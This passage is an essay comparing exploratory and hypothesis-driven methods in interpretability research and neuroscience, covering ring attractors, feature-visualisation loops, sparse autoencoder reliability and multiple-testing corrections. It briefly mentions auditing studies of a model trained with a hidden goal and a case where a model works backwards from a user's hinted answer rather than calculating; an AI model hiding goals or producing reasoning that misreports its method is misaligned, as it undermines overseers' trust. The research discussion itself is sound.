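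These examples cannot show which approach produces more surprises per experiment. They became well-known case studies partly because they were surprising, and researchers rarely publish how many graphs, probes and predictions led to no finding. Five of the nine findings come from Anthropic's research on its own models, so outsiders can look for the same mechanisms only in open models. When they cannot find a mechanism, as happened to Nanda's group with poetry, they cannot easily tell whether the original finding was wrong or the models differ.

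## Surprising findings in neuroscience

Kuzovkin describes neuroscience as traditionally hypothesis-driven, and some of the field's best-known discoveries did begin with a prediction. Others began with an accident or an open-ended search, and neuroscientists have recently begun to run such searches on a much larger scale.

### A compass predicted in theory

Many animals keep track of the direction they are facing, even in the dark. Rats have cells that each fire when the head points a particular way, and in the 1990s theorists proposed a network, called a ring attractor, that could produce this behaviour. As *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge* explains, neighbouring units in such a network connect to form a ring, and the position of one "bump" of activity on the ring represents the animal's heading. The ring is a pattern of connections,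 so the cells do not have to be physically arranged in a circle.

A ring of eight units, one for each main compass direction, can illustrate why there is only one bump. Each unit that is on outputs 1. It adds 3 to its own input and to the input of each neighbour, and subtracts 1 from the input of every unit in the ring, including itself. A unit stays on only if its total input is above 0. Suppose north and its two neighbours are on, and an experimenter then uses light to force the three southern units on at double strength.

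| Unit | Input with a bump at north | Input once light adds a stronger bump at south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| North-east, north-west | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| East, west | 3 − 3 = 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| South-east, south-west | 0 − 3 = −3 | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| South | 0 − 3 = −3 | 18 − 9 = 9 |

Before the light goes on, only the three northern units have an input above 0, so the bump maintains itself without any outside signal. When the light goes on, the stronger southern bump switches the northern units off. When the light goes off, the southern units drop to an output of 1 but stay on, as the northern ones did before. The theory therefore predicts that a strong enough artificial bump will replace the original one and remain.

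In 2015 Seelig and Jayaraman reported a bump of this kind in the fruit fly. They recorded from "compass neurons" in a doughnut-shaped part of the brain while a tethered fly walked in virtual reality. The bump moved around the doughnut as the fly turned, and kept tracking the fly's heading in darkness. However, another part of the brain might have computed the heading and passed it to these neurons.

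In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested the theory by creating a second bump. They used light to activate compass neurons at a new position while the fly was flying with its head fixed. The original bump died away, and the circuit then maintained the artificial one. If the neurons had only been relaying a heading from elsewhere, the original bump should have come back. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman calls this "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

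The experiment depended on the theory, because somebody who knew nothing about ring attractors could have seen the bump in a recording but would have had little reason to add a second one. Theorists had usually assumed that an accurate ring required a large network, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* reports that a few neurons can be enough if their connections are finely tuned. Theorists originally set out to explain the equivalent cells in mammals, but researchers have not yet been able to measure the connections between those cells.

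### Cells that respond to edges

In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They wrongly expected these cells to respond well to small spots, as cells in the retina do, so they used glass slides to project light and dark spots into the cat's eye. In his 1981 Nobel lecture, Hubel recalled that they had worked on one cell for hours without success when it suddenly began firing rapidly as they inserted a slide.

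Hubel and Wiesel found that the cell was responding to the edge of the glass slide, not to the spot on it. The edge cast a faint, straight shadow on the retina, and the cell responded only when the shadow lay within a narrow range of angles. They then tested this and other cells at systematically varied angles, and reported in 1959 that many cells in the cat's visual cortex respond most strongly to lines or edges of a particular orientation.

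The two researchers' work was exploratory in Steinle's sense, because they varied the conditions to find out which ones mattered. They spent many hours on a single cell. Exploration is therefore possible even when experiments are slow, although a laboratory can do less of it.

### Cells that respond to one person

Neuroscientists used to joke about the "grandmother cell", a neuron that would respond only to one's grandmother. The hypothesis was decades old, but according to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, few people took it seriously until researchers found cells of roughly this kind in human brains in the early 2000s.

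Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published the best-known examples in 2005. They worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures, so the researchers could not choose recording sites to suit their questions. In a first session, they showed each patient roughly 90 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which pictures excited a cell. In a later session, they showed several different pictures of each person or thing that had excited a cell.

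One cell responded to many photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly any of the other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. Nobody could have predicted that a particular cell in a particular patient would respond to Halle Berry. The first session was a search for such responses, and the second tested whether they extended to new pictures.

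The second session gives good evidence that a cell can respond to one subject in very different forms, but much weaker evidence that the cell responds to nothing else. A patient can recognise many thousands of people and things, and the researchers could show only a small sample. They later found that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series.

### Mapping activity across the mouse brain

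*An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017), the founding statement of the International Brain Laboratory, explains why the collaboration would record across the whole mouse brain during one standard task. Many brain structures take part in a decision, so the relevant signals are probably spread over large numbers of neurons. Results from separate laboratories are also difficult to combine when each uses its own task and analysis.

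Meshulam and colleagues published the resulting map in 2025, covering 75,708 well-isolated neurons from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. The main finding was that activity related to the mouse's upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain. Responses to the reward were also widespread, while responses to the picture on the screen appeared in fewer regions and neurons.

This makes some earlier evidence less persuasive. A researcher who believes that a region helps to make decisions might record there, find activity that predicts the mouse's choice, and take this as support for her hypothesis. But if most regions contain such activity, she would probably have found it in a region chosen at random, so her result doesn't show that the region is unusual.

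The map's results also depend on the choice of analysis. In one analysis, the researchers trained a program to predict from a region's activity whether the stimulus had appeared on the left or the right. This worked in many regions, including parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. However, trained mice chose correctly on 81% of trials, so a program that could detect only the coming movement would also predict the stimulus fairly well. When the researchers compared trials with the same choice but stimuli on different sides, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right.

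Even in the visual cortex, the share was at most about 10%. Meshulam and colleagues think this may be partly because they placed their probes on a grid, without checking that each neuron responded to the part of the screen where the stimulus appeared. Hubel and Wiesel, by contrast, moved the stimulus until the cell responded.

An earlier exploratory survey by a smaller group had found visual responses in unexpected parts of the midbrain, so the mapping team proposed in advance that visual signals would extend beyond the classical visual areas. The results supported this hypothesis. Signals appeared first in the visual part of the thalamus, after about 34 milliseconds, then in the primary visual cortex after about 42, and in some midbrain and hindbrain areas after 100 to 120.

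A survey by the Allen Institute found that nine out of ten visual neurons in mice did not work the way researchers had thought, according to Technology Networks. Michael Buice, one of the investigators, accepts that mouse vision may simply differ from human vision, but thinks all parts of the cortex may share a way of computing.

*In Silico* argues that without theory, and ideally several competing frameworks, a map of brain activity from surveys on this scale will be hard to turn into an explanation. For example, a recording of the ring attractor's bump did not establish where the heading came from. Researchers settled that question by using the theory to choose a disturbance.

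### A model that designs the images

A neuroscientist can show a mouse only a few thousand images in a session, which is a tiny fraction of all possible images. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, moved most of the search to an artificial network. They worked on the mouse's primary visual cortex, the area in which Hubel and Wiesel had studied cats, and proceeded as follows:

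1. They showed an awake mouse 5,000 different photographs, each for half a second, and recorded how more than 2,000 neurons responded. They showed another 100 photographs ten times each to check the model and measure the noise.
2. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to a photograph. The network also received the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed, which affect the responses.
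3. For each of 150 well-predicted neurons, they used feature visualisation on the model, adjusting an image to raise the predicted response.
4. Over the following days, they located the same neurons in the same mouse, showed it the designed images, and compared the real responses with responses to other images of equal brightness and contrast.

The last step closes the loop, because the image goes back to the animal that supplied the data.

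Many theories of early vision imply that these neurons should respond best to a Gabor patch, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. The designed images instead contained checkerboards, sharp corners and curved strokes. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that "the current dogma in the field" would have led them to expect simple edges.

To test this, the researchers searched for the best possible Gabor patch for each neuron and showed one mouse both the patches and the designed images. Of 150 neurons, 131 responded more to the designed image, 93 of them by a statistically significant margin. Only two responded significantly more to the Gabor patch. The finding is about mice, so it does not mean that Hubel and Wiesel were wrong about cats. The researchers also tested only neurons that responded reliably and whose responses the model predicted reasonably well.

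The model gave the researchers many more chances to find a good image. Showing the photographs took about an hour and a half at the pace Walker and colleagues used. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) later used the same type of model to search over 41 million pieces of photographs for ones that would excite each neuron. Showing them all to a mouse at that pace would take about 14 months without a break.

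### What the test in the animal adds

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah doubted such images because some of their content might excite the model but not the real neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to corners, and corners often appear next to fine dots in the training photographs. The model then learns to respond to both, so the designed image contains both. When the researcher shows it to the mouse, the neuron responds strongly because of the corner, and the image passes the test even though the dots don't affect the neuron.

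Showing the image to the animal therefore establishes that the whole image excites the neuron, but not that every part of it contributes. The test is still valuable because the model could have been entirely wrong. The designed images look unlike most photographs, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes predicting beyond the type of data a model was trained on as a major difficulty. Walker and colleagues checked the model's predictions for the designed images and found an average correlation of 0.68 between the predicted and observed responses.

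Researchers can go further by changing part of the image and showing it to the animal again. Ding and colleagues did this for neurons whose preferred image seemed to have two parts. Removing the content of one part reduced the neurons' real response to 74% of its original level, and removing the content of the other reduced it to 33%. Both parts therefore affected the real neurons and not only the model. This largely resolves Olah's doubt about the two parts, but not about each detail within them.

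Another approach searches for images without using a model of the neuron. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019) generates images with an artificial network and uses the recorded neuron's responses to choose which ones the next round builds on. This prevents a model's mispredictions of the neuron from adding features to the image, although features that do not matter can still survive by chance or because the generator tends to produce them. However, every step of the search uses recording time.

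### Frequency boundaries in networks and mice

Fine, dense patterns such as fur have a high spatial frequency, while smooth or blurred areas have a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of an image patch has a high frequency and the other a low one. A photograph of a hummingbird against a blurred background contains many such boundaries. The researchers did not expect these units and found them while systematically studying the early layers.

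The researchers learned how the detectors work by reading the weights. Earlier units that respond to fine patterns excite a detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, and units that respond to smooth areas do the reverse. Later units combine these detectors with others to find the edges of objects. The researchers found similar detectors in three other networks, at about the same relative depth, and suggested that animals might have them too.

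Five years later, Ding and colleagues described neurons in the mouse visual cortex that resemble these detectors. To find out how much an image could change while a neuron still responded strongly, they used a model to design 20 images for each neuron. The images differed as much as possible, but each still produced at least 85% of the best predicted response. When they showed such sets to mice, the real responses averaged 75% of the response to the best image.

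For many neurons, the 20 images had the same pattern in one part and differed in the other. The varying part always contained the same kind of texture, but it did not matter which piece of the texture appeared there. In about 77% of neurons, the varying part had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part.

This made the researchers suspect that the neurons were detecting boundaries between different frequencies. They took photographs of birds and replaced each bird and its background with stripes of various widths and angles. According to the model, 99% of the neurons preferred a patch containing a boundary to one with uniform stripes. For 39%, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency, and for another 38% they differed in both frequency and angle. The images were new, but the researchers ran this test only on the model, not in the animal, so any mistake in the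 model could have affected both the hypothesis and the test.

Ding and colleagues describe a data-driven search and mention the similarity to artificial networks in their discussion. They do not report setting out to find frequency detectors. Two groups exploring different systems seem to have arrived at a similar result, which makes it less likely that the second group found the pattern because it was looking for it. However, nobody had said in advance how similar the neurons would have to be for the 2021 suggestion to count as correct.

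The match is also only partial. The detectors in InceptionV1 compare the frequencies on two sides, while the mouse neurons also require a fixed pattern in one part. Researchers could use the network as a source of hypotheses about the mouse by testing whether the mouse also builds its detectors from separate inputs for high and low frequencies.

Ding and colleagues also used a large existing dataset to examine an old hypothesis, Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that some cells tolerate changes in an image because they combine inputs from less tolerant cells. The MICrONS dataset contains the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and a detailed map of their connections. On average, neurons scored 0.16 higher on the researchers' index of tolerance than the neurons that sent them signals. For pairs that came close enough to connect but did not, the difference was 0.14. The result agrees with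 the hypothesis, but the gap between connected and unconnected pairs is small, and all the connections came from only 19 neurons.

### Cost and habit

If neuroscientists explore less mainly because experiments are difficult, they should explore more as experiments become easier, and they have. Once they had probes that could measure hundreds of neurons at a time, they recorded across the whole mouse brain. Once they had a model on which they could test millions of images, they searched for preferred stimuli without first deciding what those might be. Ba and colleagues developed a method related to sparse autoencoders to separate the activity of single neurons into components, before such methods became popular for language models. For example, it separated dopamine neurons' response to the value of a stimulus from their response to how noticeable it was.

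Walker and colleagues explored in the model because trying another image there is easy, and they kept their limited time with the mouse for testing the results. An interpretability researcher has less reason to separate exploring from testing, because she can do both on the network itself.

But time and money cannot explain why researchers omit quick steps. Writing down a prediction before running an ablation takes a few minutes, yet preregistration is still uncommon in interpretability research. Meshulam and colleagues compared most of their results with shuffled or otherwise artificial data and corrected for having tested many regions. The same checks would often be easier on an artificial network, but Olah and Jermyn put more trust in patterns that look too elaborate to be accidental. These differences probably come from training and from what reviewers in each field expect.

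Researchers' habits matter in neuroscience too. Li and colleagues silenced parts of the motor cortex in combinations that could distinguish between competing explanations, and Kim and colleagues created a second bump of activity to test a theory's prediction about what would happen to it. They would have had to make these choices even if their experiments had been faster. These cases suggest that the time and money experiments take explain most of the difference in how often researchers in each field run exploratory experiments, while habit has more influence on what they write down beforehand and what they accept as proof.

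## What a data-driven method assumes before it sees any data

A researcher who ablates every attention head in turn makes no claim about any particular head, but she has already assumed that heads are the right components to ablate and chosen which sentences to run and which number to record. These choices limit what she can find. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs make similar choices, although many of these choices look like technical settings. Data-driven methods therefore do not need a hypothesis about each component, but they still depend on general hypotheses about what kinds of component a network has.

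### The unit of analysis

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that neurons, attention heads and layers are all unreliable units of analysis. Heads, like neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to be spread over more than one layer. Testing heads one at a time can miss a function that several heads share and cannot separate two functions that one head performs.

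Attribution graphs use learned features instead, and the resulting graph depends on how researchers define those features. Batson compares two graphs of a prompt involving Copenhagen and Denmark. When each layer has its own features, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features interact repeatedly across many layers, each time making a small improvement. Cross-layer features merge most of these interactions into a few arrows, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the repetition.

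A larger omission is that the 2025 graphs copy attention patterns without explaining them. An attention pattern is the set of scores that an attention head gives to earlier positions in the text, and the head copies information mainly from the positions with the highest scores. Batson said this was because training a transcoder is much easier when it handles one position at a time, and because his team did not know what an interpretable replacement for attention would look like. He also doubted that sparsity was a good assumption for attention.

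This matters when a model could solve a problem in more than one way. In one of Batson's examples, a user asks a hard maths question and suggests that the answer is 4. The last step is to multiply by 5, so the model works backwards from 4 and reports an intermediate result of 0.8. The graph shows that the model used the hint, but not why it did so instead of attempting the calculation. Batson suspects that attention often selects the strategy and the neurons carry it out. If so, he says, "we would be totally blind to what's going on here".

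Later work has partly fixed this. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position receiving information and one at the position it might be copied from. If these features have activations of 2 and 3, and the head's weights give the pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A researcher can now ask which features made a head attend to a particular word. However, how much a head attends to a word also depends on the scores of every other position, and the explanation still relies on a learned dictionary of features.

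### Few features at a time, added together

Sparse autoencoders assume that the network combines concepts by adding their vectors, that a stronger concept has a longer vector in the same direction, and that only a few concepts are present at once. Sharkey and colleagues think there is good evidence that networks represent some concepts this way, but they cite counterexamples to the claim that this is true of all concepts.

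The preference for few features can produce features that combine properties the network represents separately. In the earlier example of a sparse autoencoder, two units both had an activation of 3, and the penalty favoured one diagonal direction over two separate ones. The diagonal is correct if a single property drives both units. But if one unit represents "blue", the other represents "square", and the input is a blue square, the activations are the same, so the penalty still favours the diagonal and training produces a "blue square" feature. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with room for nine entries can give each combination its own entry and use one per input instead of two. A researcher would then find nine features and could miss that the network represents colour and shape separately.

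Continuous quantities cause a different problem. The small network that adds numbers by turning them into angles places the numbers around circles, and no single direction corresponds to a circle. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape with a small group of features that together cover the whole space it lies in, or with many features that each cover one stretch of it. In the second case, someone who labels the features one at a time may mistake a single scale for a list of separate concepts.

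Anything that doesn't fit the assumptions goes into the reconstruction error, which can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with their reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the compute. They also cite evidence that much of the error is predictable from the original activations, so the dictionary is missing something systematic as well as noise.

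### Dictionary size and starting weights

If sparse autoencoders found the features a network uses, dictionaries of different sizes should agree, except that larger ones would contain more detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small and two dictionaries for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B.

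The researchers added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature contained information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and adding the feature counted it twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

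Leask and colleagues also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, to test whether the features could be broken down further. An "Einstein" feature separated into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that many features are composites, but not that their parts are basic units, because the parts explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task.

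The result also depends on a dictionary's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in these weights. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of the features in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. The share was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Some features without a counterpart were still easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains one dictionary and finds no feature for a concept therefore cannot conclude that the network lacks that concept.

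Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this on a larger scale by training 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two features as the same if their directions were less than about 45 degrees apart, which is a close match in 768 dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a match in about three-quarters of the other dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose's figures were much lower, but they used larger dictionaries and a stricter matching rule.

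The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them also did less damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in activity.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries occupy much the same region of activation space. This can happen because two sets of directions can describe the same plane without sharing any direction. For example, one person might describe each location on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance north-east and north-west. To test the idea, the researchers created artificial data from 80 features with independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. New dictionaries recovered the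 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers say that instability can arise this way, but that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

How a sparse autoencoder keeps its features sparse makes a large difference. Some use the penalty described earlier, and others keep only the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

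| How the dictionary limits active features | Variation in activations reproduced | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength (about 62 active) | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (about 58 active) | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Keep only the strongest (64 active) | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable type reproduces the activations least accurately. A feature can also be stable without being a real unit of the network, because every run shares the same assumptions. If the penalty favours a "blue square" feature, such a feature may appear in all 96 dictionaries.

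### The prompts and the measure of effect

A sparse autoencoder can learn only the features that its training text activates in the model. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. A researcher who used only the first kind could wrongly conclude that the model has no concept of refusal.

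In patching and automated circuit discovery, the choice of contrasting sentences has a similar effect. In the task where GPT-2 small completes the year a war ended, for example, the original and contrasting sentences both call for a two-digit number, so a component that detects only the need for such a number behaves the same in both. Patching it changes nothing, so the algorithm removes it from the circuit. The resulting circuit explains how the model picks a late enough year but not how it comes to output a number.

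The measure of effect can hide components too. Hu and colleagues point out that the results of activation patching vary with both the replacement values and the measure. Suppose a model is about to continue "the keys", and only three words are possible. A head recognises that a verb comes next, so it adds 2 to the scores of both "are" and "is":

| | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Score for "quickly" | "are" minus "is" | Probability of "are" |
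|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head active | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 79% |
| Head ablated | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 47% |

This head has a large effect on the probability of "are" but none on the difference between the two verbs. Measuring the difference is reasonable for studying agreement between subject and verb, but the researcher will then miss the head that makes the model predict a verb at all, even if a program ablates every head in the model.

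### The labels people give to features

A feature is hard to label from the passages that activate it most if the property they share is not visible in the text. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active on a table of numbers that Batson could not understand. He asked Claude, which identified it as a table of astronomical observations with start and end times. Each observation lasted a little under 39 minutes, so one that began at a minute ending in 6 would end at a minute ending in 5. Without the earlier arithmetic prompts, a reader might have labelled the feature "tables of numbers".

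People are also more likely to pursue features they can name, which biases the findings towards concepts humans already have. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained good scores for automatic labels on a network with random weights, so labels can look convincing even when there is little to find. Batson's team then groups features by hand, so two researchers could draw different simplified graphs from the same data. An intervention can test whether a group has the predicted effect, but not whether another grouping would have worked equally well.

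### A comparison on concepts that are already known

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot directly check whether a dictionary is accurate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of training a probe to recognise a concept people have already defined. They collected 113 sets of labelled examples, such as headlines labelled by whether they appeared on a front page.

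An ordinary probe is trained directly on the model's activations. The researchers instead trained a probe on a set of features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They predicted that this would help most under difficult conditions, because features that already resemble concepts should make it easier to learn from poor data.

To avoid choosing a method after seeing the test results, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on separate validation data, and uses it on the test data. They then asked whether she would do better if her options included sparse autoencoders.

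| Condition | Result of using sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with slightly worse results overall |
| As few as 2 training examples | No average improvement |
| One class much rarer than the other | No average improvement |
| Up to half the training labels randomised | No average improvement in a direct comparison with an ordinary probe |
| Test examples of a different kind, such as another language | Often worse than an ordinary probe in a direct comparison |

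The features did make the probes easier to inspect. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature labelled as being about scientific experiments, and removing the features that looked irrelevant improved its results on unfamiliar examples. But this did not produce an overall advantage, though it was reasonable to predict one and the researchers gave the method several chances to succeed. The main results come from one model, Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the core findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

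### Finding concepts nobody has named

The strongest reply is that this was the wrong test, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, she can train a probe to detect it. The sparse autoencoder was trained without her labels and discards some of the information in the activations, so we should expect it to do worse. But if she has no concept in mind, she has nothing to label and cannot train a probe.

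Some of the same researchers had used sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses about collections of text. They find features that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks, and have a language model describe each feature in words. Each description is a hypothesis they can test on new texts. The features only have to lead to true hypotheses about the texts, so the method can succeed even if no network uses those features in its computation.

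The distinction also makes instability less damaging. If a feature in one dictionary suggests a new idea that passes a confirmatory test, it does not matter that another dictionary would have missed it. Having different dictionaries may even help, because together they suggest more ideas.

But researchers can still use known concepts to estimate how much a dictionary misses. Sharkey and colleagues say that there is usually no small set of features that matches a concept of interest. If an ordinary probe can read a known concept from the activations but the dictionary has no good feature for it, the dictionary has probably missed unknown concepts too. The argument therefore supports using sparse autoencoders to find some new concepts, but not to establish that a model has no others, which limits their value for checking that a model has no hidden goal.

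Kantamneni and colleagues also tried a task closer to discovery, using sparse autoencoders to find misleading patterns and faulty labels in datasets. The autoencoders seemed good at this. One feature appeared to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than the official labels in a standard dataset. But the researchers got similar results with simpler methods. These tasks began with labelled data, so they do not show whether sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts nobody has thought of. A fairer test would be to plant an unfamiliar concept in a model and compare sparse autoencoders with other ways of searching, such as grouping similar activations or reading the training data. The studies of Claude with a hidden goal had this form, but the teams and the AI agent used several tools, so it is difficult to tell how much the features contributed.

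### Hypothesis-driven studies make the same choices

A researcher who starts with a hypothesis also has to choose units and measures before collecting data. Li and colleagues treated each hemisphere's premotor cortex as one unit, so their experiment could not have revealed a division of labour among the cells within a hemisphere. The first linear probes of the Othello network failed largely because the researchers had labelled the discs "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours".

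Writing the hypothesis down makes some of these choices easier to see, because a reader can ask whether "black" and "white" are the right categories. The choices may still be wrong, and a failed prediction may not reveal whether the theory or the measurement was at fault. A sparse autoencoder applies the same assumptions to millions of features, so an error in them affects far more findings. But researchers can retrain it with different assumptions and see what changes, as Gerasimov and colleagues did when they compared five types of sparse autoencoder. A neuroscientist who silenced the wrong group of cells would need more animals to repeat the experiment.

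### Treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues propose that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They warn against assuming that a network is organised at whatever level a method happened to produce results. Neuroscientists once explained object recognition by highly selective cells, but later found that large groups of cells carry much of the information jointly. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still tell which task an animal was doing from the population's activity after excluding the individually selective neurons.

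In practice, the researcher first has to say exactly what she wants to explain, because different questions may call for different units. She then compares her unit with larger and smaller ones, though she need not try every possibility. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, she might propose that a group of "Texas" features carries the model's knowledge of the state, and test the proposal as follows:

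1. Remove the group and check whether a probe can still read "Texas" from the remaining activations. If it can, and the model still answers "Austin", the group is too small or is the wrong unit.
2. Remove single features, or a few neurons, and see whether that has the same effect. If it does, the group is larger than necessary.
3. Repeat the work with a dictionary of another size or with different starting weights. If the individual features change but removing the region they occupy has the same effect, the region is a better unit than any one feature.

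Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control, much as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without regarding one level as the real one. Researchers can still test whether a unit suits a given purpose. A group of features may be a good unit for changing the model's answer about Dallas and a poor one for explaining how the model learned geography, and a researcher could be wrong about either.

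Repeating the work with another dictionary is feasible for a model as small as GPT-2. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this would require training another transcoder with tens of millions of features, which only Anthropic could do.

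## Whether many cheap experiments produce more false findings

Even a researcher who has chosen suitable units can find effects that do not exist. If she runs thousands of tests, some will look positive by chance. Interpretability researchers can run far more tests than neuroscientists, but they can also repeat a test far more easily. Whether they end up with more false findings depends on whether they use experiments to check their results as well as to look for them.

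### Multiple testing

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a test has a 5% chance of producing a significant result when no effect exists.

Testing whether each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affects each of 20 behaviours takes 2,880 tests. If no head affected any of the behaviours, about 144 tests would still be statistically significant at the 5% level (2,880 × 0.05).

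The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 2,880, or about 0.000017. This limits the chance of any false positive across the 2,880 tests to at most 5%, but it misses many real effects that are not very strong.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher reports. For a limit of 5%, she proceeds as follows:

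1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k a threshold of 0.05 × k ÷ (number of tests).
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no greater than its threshold.
4. Report the result at that rank and every result above it in the list.

An example with ten tests shows the difference:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
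| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.2 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 |

The result at rank 4 is the last to meet its threshold, so she reports the first four results, including the one at rank 2, which missed its own threshold. She would have reported six results without a correction and only one with the Bonferroni correction.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

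Neuroscientists faced this problem when brain scanners began to produce thousands of measurements at once. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity from changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical scan covers about 130,000 voxels, so even at a significance threshold of 0.001, about 130 would pass by chance.

*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a dead salmon. The researchers put it in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. With a threshold of 0.001 and a minimum cluster of three voxels, they found activity in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a false discovery rate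 of 25%.

All the major fMRI software packages already included such corrections. But Bennett and colleagues counted 490 fMRI studies from 2008 in five journals, and only 347 (71%) had used one. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

*The Failure of Blobology* criticizes the salmon study, attributing the salmon's activity to scanner artifacts and pointing out that statisticians already knew the dangers of testing many variables. If the signal did come from an artifact, correcting for the number of tests would be the wrong remedy. Scanning something that cannot respond would still be useful, because it shows researchers what their analysis reports when there is no response to detect.

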